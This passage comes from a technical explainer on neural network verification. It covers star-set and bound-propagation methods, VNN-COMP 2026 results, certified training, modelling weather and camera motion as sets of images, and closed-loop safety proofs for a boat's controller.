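The matrix C and the vector d define the inequalities. The example starts with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −1 and 1. Multiplying a star by a weight matrix is easy because only the centre and the directions change. The first layer turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the set of possible (z₁, z₂) is a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The point (2, 2), which was included in the interval arithmetic bounds, lies outside this diamond.

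An exact star method cuts the star in two at each unstable ReLU by adding an inequality, and sets the unit's value to zero on the negative side. The example ends with four pieces, and y is at most 2 on each. Because the number of pieces can double with every unstable unit, an approximate version keeps one star and encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For the example, it gives y ≤ 3, the same bound as CROWN.

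ImageStar applies the idea to images. The centre is a photograph, and each direction is also an image, such as a single bright pixel if only that pixel may change. Convolution is linear, so the method can apply it directly to the centre and each direction. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch, needs further splits or an approximation.

Bound propagation is the best choice for large networks and images. Constraint solvers handle queries with many linear conditions linking inputs and outputs, but the growing number of case splits soon makes them slow. Star sets return a whole set of outputs, which is useful when that set feeds into the next step of a vehicle's motion. The exact star-set method can also return every counterexample instead of just one. In a 2026 competition, the star-set tool nnenum proved 139 properties of the small ACAS Xu networks, as many as alpha-beta-CROWN.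 For convolutional networks that recognise objects in rooms, nnenum proved 50 and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93, although nnenum ran without a graphics processor. NNV, another star-set tool, which starts with coarse calculations and turns to exact ones only if they fail, proved 92.

### What NP-completeness implies

Elsaleh and colleagues note that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a linear program can find the counterexample quickly if given the correct on-or-off state of every unit, and that any problem with quickly checkable solutions, including many famously hard ones, can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network.

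For example, a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables can be rewritten by making each variable a network input between 0 and 1. The condition "a or not b or c" becomes the expression 1 − ReLU(b − a − c), which is 0 when the condition fails and 1 when it holds. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether some set of inputs makes every condition's expression equal 1 and every check equal 0 can therefore solve the puzzle.

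Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can be fast on every network. This worst-case limit doesn't apply to incomplete methods such as a single backward pass, which takes a predictable amount of time whether or not its bound is useful. It also gives little indication of how hard a particular network is to verify. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. When researchers first checked these networks, some properties took days and some checks never finished. By 2026, three tools could settle each of the 186 benchmark queries within 116 seconds, and alpha-beta-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. The rudder controller, with its four inputs, could be a network of this kind.

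The difficulty of a proof depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units. How many units are unstable depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Relusplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable, which makes a property harder to prove even though the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

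### VNN-COMP 2026

The best comparison of verifiers is the annual competition VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and a second track had 6 more benchmarks with 245 queries. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored nothing. The tool with the most points on a benchmark received a score of 100 for it and the others a proportional share, so the maximum for the main track was 2,400. alpha-beta-CROWN won with 2,344.0, ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5).

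| Place | Tool | Main method | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | Bound propagation with splitting | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Mixture, with splitting on a graphics processor | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes (stars whose coefficients vary independently) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Bounds combined with logical clause learning | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
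| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Attack search and bound propagation, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The field had grown since the previous year, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. alpha-beta-CROWN won that year too. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

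SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and stops without splitting if the bounds are too loose. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The gap somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because several image benchmarks excluded the queries that a plain CROWN pass could prove.

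The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. A network's size alone does not determine how hard its queries are. The VGGNet16 queries ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the small changes leave most of the network stable. Two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but alpha-beta-CROWN settled only 123 of their 200 queries within 100 seconds per query.

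In all, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to give a valid answer to 209 main-track queries, and 207 of these concerned networks that process or generate images. The benchmark closest to the boat's buoy detector used a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2 on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove was that at least one box still correctly marks the object after small pixel changes. alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 queries, but a camera on a boat produces far larger images. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any of the 45 queries, and alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Several tools can now handle small controllers, but perception networks are often still too difficult for them.

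For a safety argument, a wrong proof is worse than a timeout. The penalties in the table cover both wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues do not report them separately. Agate, the tool in last place, probably received most of its 955 penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples, because its developer found a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Wrong proofs are also hard to catch because the organisers usually don't know the true answer. They reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

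SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports that the property holds if neither violates it. Its own description calls this method unsound. On one benchmark it declared 59 of 60 properties true, and the sound tools confirmed all 59, so the results did not reveal that SobolBox had proved none of them. Similarly, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That benchmark was unlikely to expose an error because its designers had removed most queries with findable counterexamples. ACT received 10 penalties on other benchmarks.

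SoundnessBench tests for such errors with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. alpha-beta-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight. An engineer who needs stronger assurance than a tool's good record would want a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Larger networks and repeated queries

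A verifier can run out of memory on a graphics processor before it reaches the time limit. A draft of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* measured this on image classifiers built from residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut around them. With 24 gigabytes of memory, the verifiers alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT could handle up to 9 blocks, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has 16.

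CoVeNN, the method proposed there, cuts the network into consecutive parts and verifies them one at a time. The guarantee proved for one part's outputs becomes the assumption about the next part's inputs. CoVeNN first computes a safe but loose range for each value at the cut. If the last part can't be verified with these ranges, CoVeNN runs sample inputs to see which values occur and guesses a range between the sampled one and the safe one. It then uses an existing verifier to check the guess. If the check fails, it widens the guess to the range that the verifier could prove and continues. In a small demonstration, one value had a safe range of −10 to 10 and a sampled range of −4 to 4. The verifier could not prove the guess of −5 to 5 but could prove −7 to 7, which was enough to finish the proof.

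In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) report that CoVeNN verified nearly 7 times more problems than the leading verifiers on 7 networks and 140 properties. Much of that gain comes from networks on which the other verifiers run out of memory. However, using a separate range for each value at a cut loses the relationships between those values. For example, if the two-unit network is cut after its ReLU units, the tightest range for each unit is 0 to 2. These ranges again give y ≤ 4, and refining them cannot improve that bound. CoVeNN therefore uses rules that favour cuts with few connections and large parts. It also cannot disprove a property, because it returns only "proved" or "unknown".

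Engineers usually ask several questions about a network. To find the largest pixel change that a classifier tolerates, for example, a verifier may test a large change, then half of it, then something in between. Most verifiers start from scratch each time, but Elsaleh and colleagues save each combination of unit states that cannot lead to a counterexample. Suppose the claim about the two-unit network were y < 1.5. The input (1, 0) disproves it, but when both sums are negative, y = 0, so that case cannot contain a counterexample. If the engineer then checks the same claim for inputs between −0.7 and 0.7, the verifier can skip that case.

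The reuse is sound only when the new query is stricter, meaning that its input set and its set of forbidden outputs both lie inside the old ones. The gains depend on how often that happens. The researchers added the method to Marabou and tried it on three tasks:

- They searched for the largest tolerable change to 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
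- They checked 491 queries about a stability certificate for spacecraft docking, splitting the inputs whenever a query timed out. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, the largest gain of the three.
- They looked for the smallest set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign classifier's answer. The average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, though the method reached small sets sooner.

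All of this assumes a fixed network. If the engineers retrain it, the saved combinations no longer apply.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can also make the proof easier by changing the network. Certified training computes bounds on the network's output over a small region around each training example and penalises the network when the worst output within those bounds would be wrong. This favours weights for which bounds that take little compute are tight.

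In the example, interval arithmetic failed to prove the claim because it gave only y ≤ 4. If training multiplied the second unit by 0.2, interval arithmetic would give y ≤ 2.4, which proves the claim. But the output at the input (1, −1) would fall from 2 to 0.4. If 2 was the correct output there, the change would make the network easier to verify but less accurate.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for VNN-COMP 2026, three standard and three with wider layers, and used alpha-beta-CROWN to check each on 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no pixel change up to the stated limit alters the label. The limits are fractions of the full brightness range. CIFAR-10 has 10 object classes and TinyImageNet has 200.

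| Images and pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts (1,000 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

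Good classifiers trained only for accuracy label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even the weaker guarantee noticeably lowers accuracy. Raising the limit from 2 to 8 brightness levels lowers the standard network's accuracy by another 26 percentage points. A buoy detector that is wrong on more than four images in ten would be of little use, even if all its correct answers came with a proof.

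For the smallest CIFAR-10 change, the wide network is 1.8 points more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower and it has more than twice as many timeouts. Part of that drop may therefore come from true properties that the verifier could not prove in time. Even if every timeout occurred on a true property of a correctly labelled image, the wide network's certified accuracy would be only about 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard one.

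## Describing weather, light and viewpoint as sets of images

The usual robustness property lets every pixel change by a small amount, independently of its neighbours. This is a fair model of electronic noise in a camera, but weather, light and viewpoint change images differently. Haze brightens all the dark pixels together by a large amount. Glare turns a patch of grey water white, and drops of spray on the lens blur or hide whatever is behind them. At dusk the whole image darkens. When the boat rolls by 1 degree, the horizon in an image 640 pixels wide moves up by about 5.6 pixels at one edge and down by the same amount at the other, so some pixels switch from sea to sky. A limit of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), excludes all of these images. A limit high enough to include them would also include a huge number of images that none of these conditions could produce.

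### Haze as a single unknown

Haze blocks part of the light from a scene and adds scattered daylight. If it is equally dense across the whole image, each pixel follows the formula

pixel = t·J + (1 − t)·A

Haze changes a pixel's value from J in clear air to tJ + (1 − t)A, where A is the brightness of the haze and t is the transmission, the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. For a dark buoy with J = 0.2 in haze of brightness A = 0.9, a transmission of t = 0.4 raises the pixel's value to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62. Limiting the change in each pixel to 0.01 would cover only values of t above about 0.986, where the haze is too faint to notice.

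An engineer could instead give each pixel its own range, from its clear value to its haziest one. For a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, this set is a box with 307,200 independent ranges. It contains every hazy version of the photograph, but also images that haze can't produce. Suppose the water behind the buoy has a clear value of 0.5. Its range is 0.5 to 0.74, which overlaps the buoy's range of 0.2 to 0.62. The box therefore includes an image in which buoy and water both have the value 0.55, making the buoy invisible. Haze that follows the formula can't produce this image, because it always leaves the water brighter than the buoy by 0.3t, which is at least 0.12. But since the image is in the box and no detector could find the buoy in it, the verifier can't prove the property.

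The true family of hazy images has only one free number, t. To search over t alone, the engineer rewrites the formula as

pixel = A + (J − A)·t

For a given photograph and haze brightness, J and A are constants, so each pixel is t times a weight plus an offset, which is what a network layer computes. The engineer adds the haze formula in front of the detector as a layer whose only input is t. The buoy's pixels get the weight −0.7, the water's pixels get −0.4, and all get the offset 0.9. The verifier then checks a network with one input between 0.4 and 1.

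The extra layer also tightens the bounds inside the detector. For example, a unit might detect the edge of the buoy by computing ReLU(water − buoy − 0.1). With the extra layer, the sum inside the ReLU is 0.3t − 0.1, which lies between 0.02 and 0.2, so the unit is always on. The box only bounds the sum between −0.22 and 0.44, so the unit is unstable and the verifier has to relax or split it. If the bounds are still too loose, the range of t can be cut into 100 parts to give 100 cases, whereas halving the range of every pixel would give 2³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ cases.

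In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) added this haze formula to the verifier Marabou and applied it to two small classifiers of speed-limit signs. For each of 30 images, they computed the least haze that changed the label, and the smallest change that did so when each pixel could vary independently. Which network was more robust sometimes depended on the measure. On one image, the first network failed at a pixel change of 0.002 and the second at 0.006, but the first withstood haze until 1 − t reached 0.62 and the second only until 0.53. For all 30 images, the proofs confirmed the haze limits found by simply testing hazy images.

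The haze brightness A can also vary. The term (1 − t)·A then multiplies two unknowns, which makes the formula nonlinear. Replacing this term with a new variable B = (1 − t)·A gives pixel = t·J + B, which is linear in t and B. If A lies between 0.8 and 0.95, then B lies between 0.8(1 − t) and 0.95(1 − t).

### Haze that depends on distance

Uniform haze is a poor model at sea, where one image may show both a nearby buoy and a distant ship. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze requires more complex models. A common one sets the transmission for each pixel to

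t = e^(−βd)

where d is the distance to the object in that pixel and β is the density of the haze. Suppose the buoy is 60 metres away, the ship is 600 metres away, and β ranges from 0 to 0.005 per metre. In the thickest haze, the buoy's transmission is 0.74 and the ship's is 0.05. The ship's transmission is always the tenth power of the buoy's, so the image no longer changes along a straight line as the haze thickens. A single linear layer can't produce this family of images.

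A verifier can enclose each curve between straight lines, as it does for a ReLU. For the ship, the line joining the two ends of the curve lies up to 0.32 above the curve, which is very loose for a transmission between 0 and 1. Splitting the range of β into ten equal parts reduces the largest error to about 0.01. The enclosure is sound either way, but the verifier then has ten cases to check instead of one.

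This only works if the engineer knows the distances, which a photograph doesn't record. On flat water, the engineer can calculate the distance to a point on the surface from the camera's height and the point's angle below the horizon, but waves and pitching introduce errors. If every pixel's distance is uncertain, every pixel has its own unknown, and the set starts to resemble the box again. Fog banks cause a similar problem because β varies across the image.

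### Brightness, contrast, blur and camera movement

A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a simple contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same number. Either fits into an extra layer with one input. The camera can't record values below 0 or above 1, so the formula also has to clip them. Two ReLUs do this exactly:

clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

The resulting set contains every image the formula can produce, but not a real photograph taken at night, because the camera compensates for low light with a longer exposure or more amplification, which adds motion blur and noise.

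Another approach is to choose a few altered images and verify every blend of them (their convex hull). *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) does this for brightness with three images: the original, a darker copy and a brighter copy. The blends include every brightness in between, unless pixel values are clipped at the ends of the scale, in which case some can be missing. For example, suppose two pixels have the values 254 and 100 on a scale that ends at 255, and the brighter copy adds 2, giving 255 and 102. Brightening the original by 1 gives 255 and 101, but no blend produces those values, because the first pixel reaches 255 only in the brighter copy, where the second is 102. The error here is one brightness level, but it could be larger with a wide brightness range and sunlit water.

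Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This operation is linear for a fixed amount of blur, but the weights change nonlinearly with the amount. Suppose the strongest blur leaves 47% of the light from a single bright pixel in place and spreads the rest over two pixels on each side, with 3% reaching each outer pixel. An equal blend of the sharp and blurred images leaves about 74% in the centre and puts 1.5% in each outer pixel, whereas a real blur that leaves 74% in the centre puts less than 0.1% in each outer pixel. The blends therefore miss most of the intermediate blurs. A sound set would need limits on every weight, but these limits would also admit images that no lens produces.

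Rotation is harder still, because a pixel's value changes abruptly from sea to sky when the camera tilts and the horizon crosses it. Blending two photographs with differently tilted horizons gives two faint horizons rather than one at an angle in between. A sound method is to divide the range of movement into small intervals and find the lowest and highest value of each pixel within each interval.

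The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, uses such pixel limits for a camera moving inside a room. Its designers computed the views from a dense three-dimensional point cloud. If the computation missed no views and the point cloud matches the room, the box contains every view in the interval. It also contains many images the camera could never produce. Each box covers only a tiny movement, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. A boat turning at 2 degrees per second turns 0.4 degrees between images taken 0.2 seconds apart, and covering that turn would take about 800 boxes.

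### Learned models of weather

There is no simple formula for spray or for sunlight on waves, so engineers can train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. They place it in front of the network under test, like the haze layer, and the verifier searches over the generator's inputs. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition does this for handwritten digits, with a generator that has learned to slant them.

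Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to steering. They trained an autoencoder on images from a driving simulator. Its encoder network compresses each image to a few numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. To cover disturbances, they also trained it on images altered by brightness changes, rotation, shifts and motion blur. They then grouped the compressed images by steering command and joined the decoder to the controller, so that a verifier could check, for example, that every point in the region for left turns leads to a left turn.

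Such a proof covers only the images that the decoder can produce, and a camera may record others. Training reduces the average difference between original and rebuilt images but doesn't remove it, so a real photograph may lie outside the set. A photograph showing a kind of spray that was missing from the training data may lie far outside it. The engineer could allow an extra pixel error around each generated image, but would have to estimate its size from data, which would make the guarantee partly statistical.

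### What counts as a correct box, mask or keypoint

For a classifier, "correct" usually means that the label stays the same. A detector also draws a box around each object, and the box can shift slightly without harm. The usual measure of the box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and a requirement might be an IoU of at least 0.7.

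*VerifIoU* (2024) bounds this ratio for a network that draws a single box around a runway. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 horizontally, and the verifier has shown that the predicted box starts at 0 and ends somewhere between 8 and 12. Both boxes have the same height. The IoU is 8/10 if the predicted box ends at 8 and 10/12 if it ends at 12, so its minimum is 0.8 and the requirement holds. Bounding the shared and combined widths separately gives a minimum of only 8/12, or 0.67, which is too low to prove the requirement. That bound combines the smallest shared width, 8, with the largest combined width, 12, which can't occur together. *VerifIoU* compares both kinds of bound and favours the one that treats the ratio as a whole.

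Detectors such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") propose many boxes at once. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, a cut-down YOLOv2 proposes five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in all. The property to be verified requires at least one box to identify the object with enough confidence, so a detector could satisfy it and still report nonexistent objects elsewhere. The property also applies to the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression, the ordinary code that removes duplicate boxes. *VerifIoU* leaves this step and YOLO detectors to future work.

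A segmentation network assigns a class, such as water or obstacle, to every pixel. Requiring the whole mask to stay the same is too strict, because pixels along an outline may change class harmlessly. For the boat, a more useful requirement would limit how many obstacle pixels can turn into water. Verifiers can handle some segmentation networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists 39 proofs by alpha-beta-CROWN for a U-Net, a common segmentation design.

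Keypoints are known landmarks on an object, such as the corners of a runway. The network finds them in the image, and ordinary geometry code works out the camera's position and orientation from them. Errors in different keypoints can cancel out. For example, a boat could estimate its distance from a buoy using the height in the image between the buoy's top and its waterline. If the network places both points 3 pixels too low, the height is still correct. A joint requirement that the two errors differ by at most 2 pixels allows this case, while separate limits that guarantee the same accuracy, such as 1 pixel for each point, rule it out.

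### Proofs for aircraft keypoints

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues from Boeing and Imperial College London checked a network that helps an aircraft estimate its pose (position and orientation) during landing. The network is a U-Net with 75 layers and about 2 million parameters. It takes a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels and produces 16 heatmaps, one for each runway landmark, in which the brightest pixel marks the keypoint. The researchers extended the verifier Venus to handle this design and required every keypoint to stay at exactly the same pixel.

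They checked 20 images with a limit of three hours per query. For brightness shifts of up to 0.05, they proved 16 and found counterexamples for 4. For contrast changes of up to 0.05, they proved 18 and found counterexamples for 2. Independent noise was much harder to verify. At a limit of 0.001, a fiftieth of the brightness shift, they proved none, found 8 counterexamples and ran out of time on 12. They could prove all 20 only at 0.00000001 or less. The counterexamples show that the network is sensitive to noise, and the timeouts show that the larger set of possible images is also harder to search. When they allowed noise only in neighbourhoods around the keypoints, the network withstood noise of 0.01 on every image for neighbourhoods of size 2, but on none for size 64.

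Luo and Liu replaced the exact-pixel requirement with joint linear limits on all the keypoint errors. They derived these limits from a tolerance for the final pose of 10 degrees of rotation about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres of position error along the three axes. Their network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and it finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft in colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

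The verifier first computes an overapproximation of the set of possible heatmaps. An optimisation program then searches this set for heatmaps whose brightest pixels violate the joint limits. If there are none, the property is proved; otherwise the result is "unknown". The program starts with about 94,000 binary variables, one for each pixel of each heatmap. Discarding pixels that can never be the brightest leaves about 50 variables in the easier cases.

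The table gives the share of images proved with joint limits and with an earlier method that limits each keypoint separately. The last column gives the share that passed 100 random tests. The objects are pictures of people, vehicles and similar things, pasted to overlap the aircraft.

| Change to the image | Pose tolerance | Joint limits | Separate limits | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, up to 1% | Full | 99.5% | 54.0% | 100% |
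| Contrast, up to 1% | Half | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Contrast, up to 1% | One fifth | 64.7% | 0% | 98.4% |
| Contrast, up to 1% | One tenth | 8.2% | 0% | 84.5% |
| Four overlapping objects | Full | 51.6% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Four overlapping objects | Half | 46.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Four overlapping objects | One fifth | 20.9% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Four overlapping objects | One tenth | 1.9% | 0% | 67.9% |

The joint limits make a large difference, especially at half the tolerance, where nothing could be proved with separate limits. But a contrast change of 1% is barely visible, and the brightness changes, which gave similar results, were at most 2 levels out of 255. At a tenth of the tolerance, the contrast percentages refer only to the 97 of 200 original images in which the network located the keypoints accurately enough. The percentages for four overlapping objects refer to only 53 images at that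 tolerance. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between proofs and tests to loose overapproximation, although 100 random tests can also miss real failures.

The sets for pasted objects are also limited to the chosen pictures and their blends, in which the objects are partly transparent. They generally don't include an image of the same person standing one step to the left. The guarantee applies to the keypoints and only approximately to the pose, because Luo and Liu used a linear approximation to convert between the two tolerances.

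### The maritime search-and-rescue benchmark

*Benchmark: Object Detection for Maritime Search and Rescue* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) poses a much larger verification problem. Its YOLO detector has millions of parameters and looks for people and other objects in images from SeaDronesSee, a dataset for finding people in open water. The properties concern robustness to changes near the objects, not across the whole image. This reduces the number of pixels to vary and focuses on those that show a swimmer or a boat. However, the properties don't cover glare across the whole image, or a distant whitecap that the detector mistakes for a person. For future work, Kirov and colleagues suggest more meaningful changes, such as turning a life jacket from red to blue, which would require identifying exactly which pixels show the jacket.

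The 2023 verification competition listed a benchmark called "Collins YOLO robustness" but did not score it. This is probably the maritime detector, because Kirov and Rollini also wrote the paper on another benchmark from the aerospace company Collins. The later competitions included a "Collins Aerospace benchmark" with six queries, probably from the same source. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports counterexamples to all six, each found in about 13 to 15 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT and alpha-beta-CROWN again found counterexamples to all six in 2025.

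These results show little about whether verifiers can prove properties of a detector this size, because all six properties were false and counterexamples can be found without computing bounds. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar object detectors, describes formal verification as infeasible in most cases for networks of realistic size and searches for counterexamples instead. Verifiers have, however, proved properties of other YOLO networks. On the 2025 benchmark CCTSDB YOLO, PyRAT and alpha-beta-CROWN each proved 11 queries and disproved 28. A fairer test of the maritime detector would include true properties, such as robustness to very small changes in an image of a large, clearly visible boat.

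## Proving safety when a network steers the vehicle

Perception networks are hard to specify and bound, so most closed-loop tools leave them out. These tools check whether the controller network's commands keep the vehicle safe when the network receives the vehicle's true position, heading and speed. For the boat, this means assuming that a perfect navigation system feeds the network that sets the rudder and throttle.

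### One control cycle at a time

The vehicle moves continuously, but the controller acts only at fixed intervals, such as every fifth of a second. In between, the software holds the last command:

ẋ = f(x, u), with u = N(x) at the latest sample

The state is x, its rate of change is ẋ, the command is u, and N is the controller network. The function f contains the plant's equations of motion. For nonlinear equations there is no general way to compute the exact reachable set, so tools compute an overapproximation. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, build it up one control cycle at a time:

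1. Start with the set of possible states and bound the commands that the network can give for them, using the methods for single networks.
2. Combine the states and commands into one set of pairs.
3. Treat the command as an extra state that doesn't change, and compute everywhere the pairs can go before the next sample.
4. Check that this set stays clear of the unsafe states.
5. Drop the old command and repeat from the states at the end of the cycle.

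The check in step 4 has to cover the whole cycle, not only its end. A boat travelling at 8 metres per second moves 1.6 metres in a fifth of a second, so a check made only at the sampling instants could miss a collision with a narrow pontoon.

### Keeping the link between position and command

Step 2 largely determines whether the method works. Suppose x is the boat's cross-track error, its distance in metres to the right of a planned track. Twice a second, a network chooses a sideways speed u in metres per second, so that

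x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u

The network has learned to steer the boat back towards the track, roughly by the rule u = −x. A verifier has proved that the network's output is always within 0.1 of this rule, so u = −x + e with |e| ≤ 0.1. The boat starts within 1 metre of the track.

Interval arithmetic bounds x and u separately. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −1.1 and 1.1, and the next x could be as large as 1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.55. The bound grows to 2.375 metres after the second step and 63 metres after the tenth, which is five seconds from the start. These bounds include a boat 1 metre to the right of the track steering further right at full speed, which the network never commands.

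Substituting the rule for u before computing any bounds keeps the link:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5(−x(k) + e) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5e

Now the largest possible error shrinks from 1 metre to 0.55 and then to 0.325.

If wind and current also push the boat by at most 0.2 metres per step, a radius of r becomes 0.5r + 0.05 + 0.2. Starting from 1 metre, the radius falls to 0.75, then 0.625, and settles at 0.5, where r = 0.5r + 0.25. The controller can't guarantee a smaller radius, because a steady push of 0.2 metres per step combined with the network's worst error would keep the boat half a metre off the track.

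In this example, checking a single step also proves safety for all time. A boat within 1 metre of the track is within 0.75 metres one step later, so it can never leave the 1-metre corridor. Finding a set of states that the vehicle can never leave is much harder for most vehicles, and reachability tools usually check a fixed number of cycles instead. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves safety for a car driving straight along a highway, for trips of any length and arbitrary values of the model's parameters. The network's commands must satisfy conditions derived from that proof.

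### Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes and star sets

Early closed-loop methods often had large overapproximation errors, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Later tools represent the reachable set in forms that preserve more of the dependence between the state and the network's command.

A Taylor model writes each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder, an interval that covers all the errors. If the cross-track error starts at s, then after one step without wind it is 0.5s plus a remainder of at most 0.05. The polynomial keeps track of how the steering command depends on the cross-track error, but in the simplest version the remainder doesn't. After the second step, the remainder has therefore grown to 0.125 and the total bound is 0.375, compared with the exact 0.325. By the sixth step the bound is wider than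 the starting set, although the boat has been converging on the track throughout. Kochdumper and colleagues blame this kind of growth for making two earlier tools, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, slow.

A polynomial zonotope gives each error a name instead of adding them all to one interval. After two steps, the cross-track error is

0.25s + 0.025β₁ + 0.05β₂

where s, β₁ and β₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The name β₁ appears in both the position and the command, so the two effects partly cancel and the bound is exactly 0.325. The expression may also contain powers and products such as s², which allow the set to curve. Suppose the boat travels 100 metres on a heading known only to within 30 degrees either way. Its possible positions form an arc, and any convex set that contains the arc also contains points 13 metres short of it. A curved set can follow the arc more closely. The price is that the expression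 gets longer with every layer of the network and every cycle. The tool must keep merging small terms, and each merger loses part of the link.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared the running times of their method, which uses polynomial zonotopes, with published times for other tools. On a cruise-control benchmark, Verisig 2.0 took 1,512 seconds, POLAR took 312 and their method took 2. The published times were measured on other computers, but this can hardly explain a more than hundredfold difference. However, their method failed to verify one small benchmark that POLAR verified in 3 seconds.

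Star sets preserve the link between the state and the command by using the same coefficients for both. In a closed loop, however, the splits of the exact star method multiply with each cycle. With three unstable units per cycle, there could be 8 pieces after one cycle and about a billion after ten. Early tools therefore merged the pieces into one box or convex set, which brought back the overapproximation. Stars also suit only linear equations of motion, and a turning boat is nonlinear because its velocity along the track depends on the cosine of its heading. The closed-loop tool in *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) handles only linear plants. NNV, the star-set tool from the competition for single networks, passes nonlinear plants to another tool, CORA (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

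The methods that work best on large networks can also cover the vehicle's motion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats one cycle of the controller and plant as a single calculation and bounds its result. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) join many cycles into one calculation and express the final state's bounds in terms of the starting state. Their tool, CLIPPER, first tries a faster calculation that encloses the states in a box after each cycle, and keeps the links between cycles only when the boxes are too loose.

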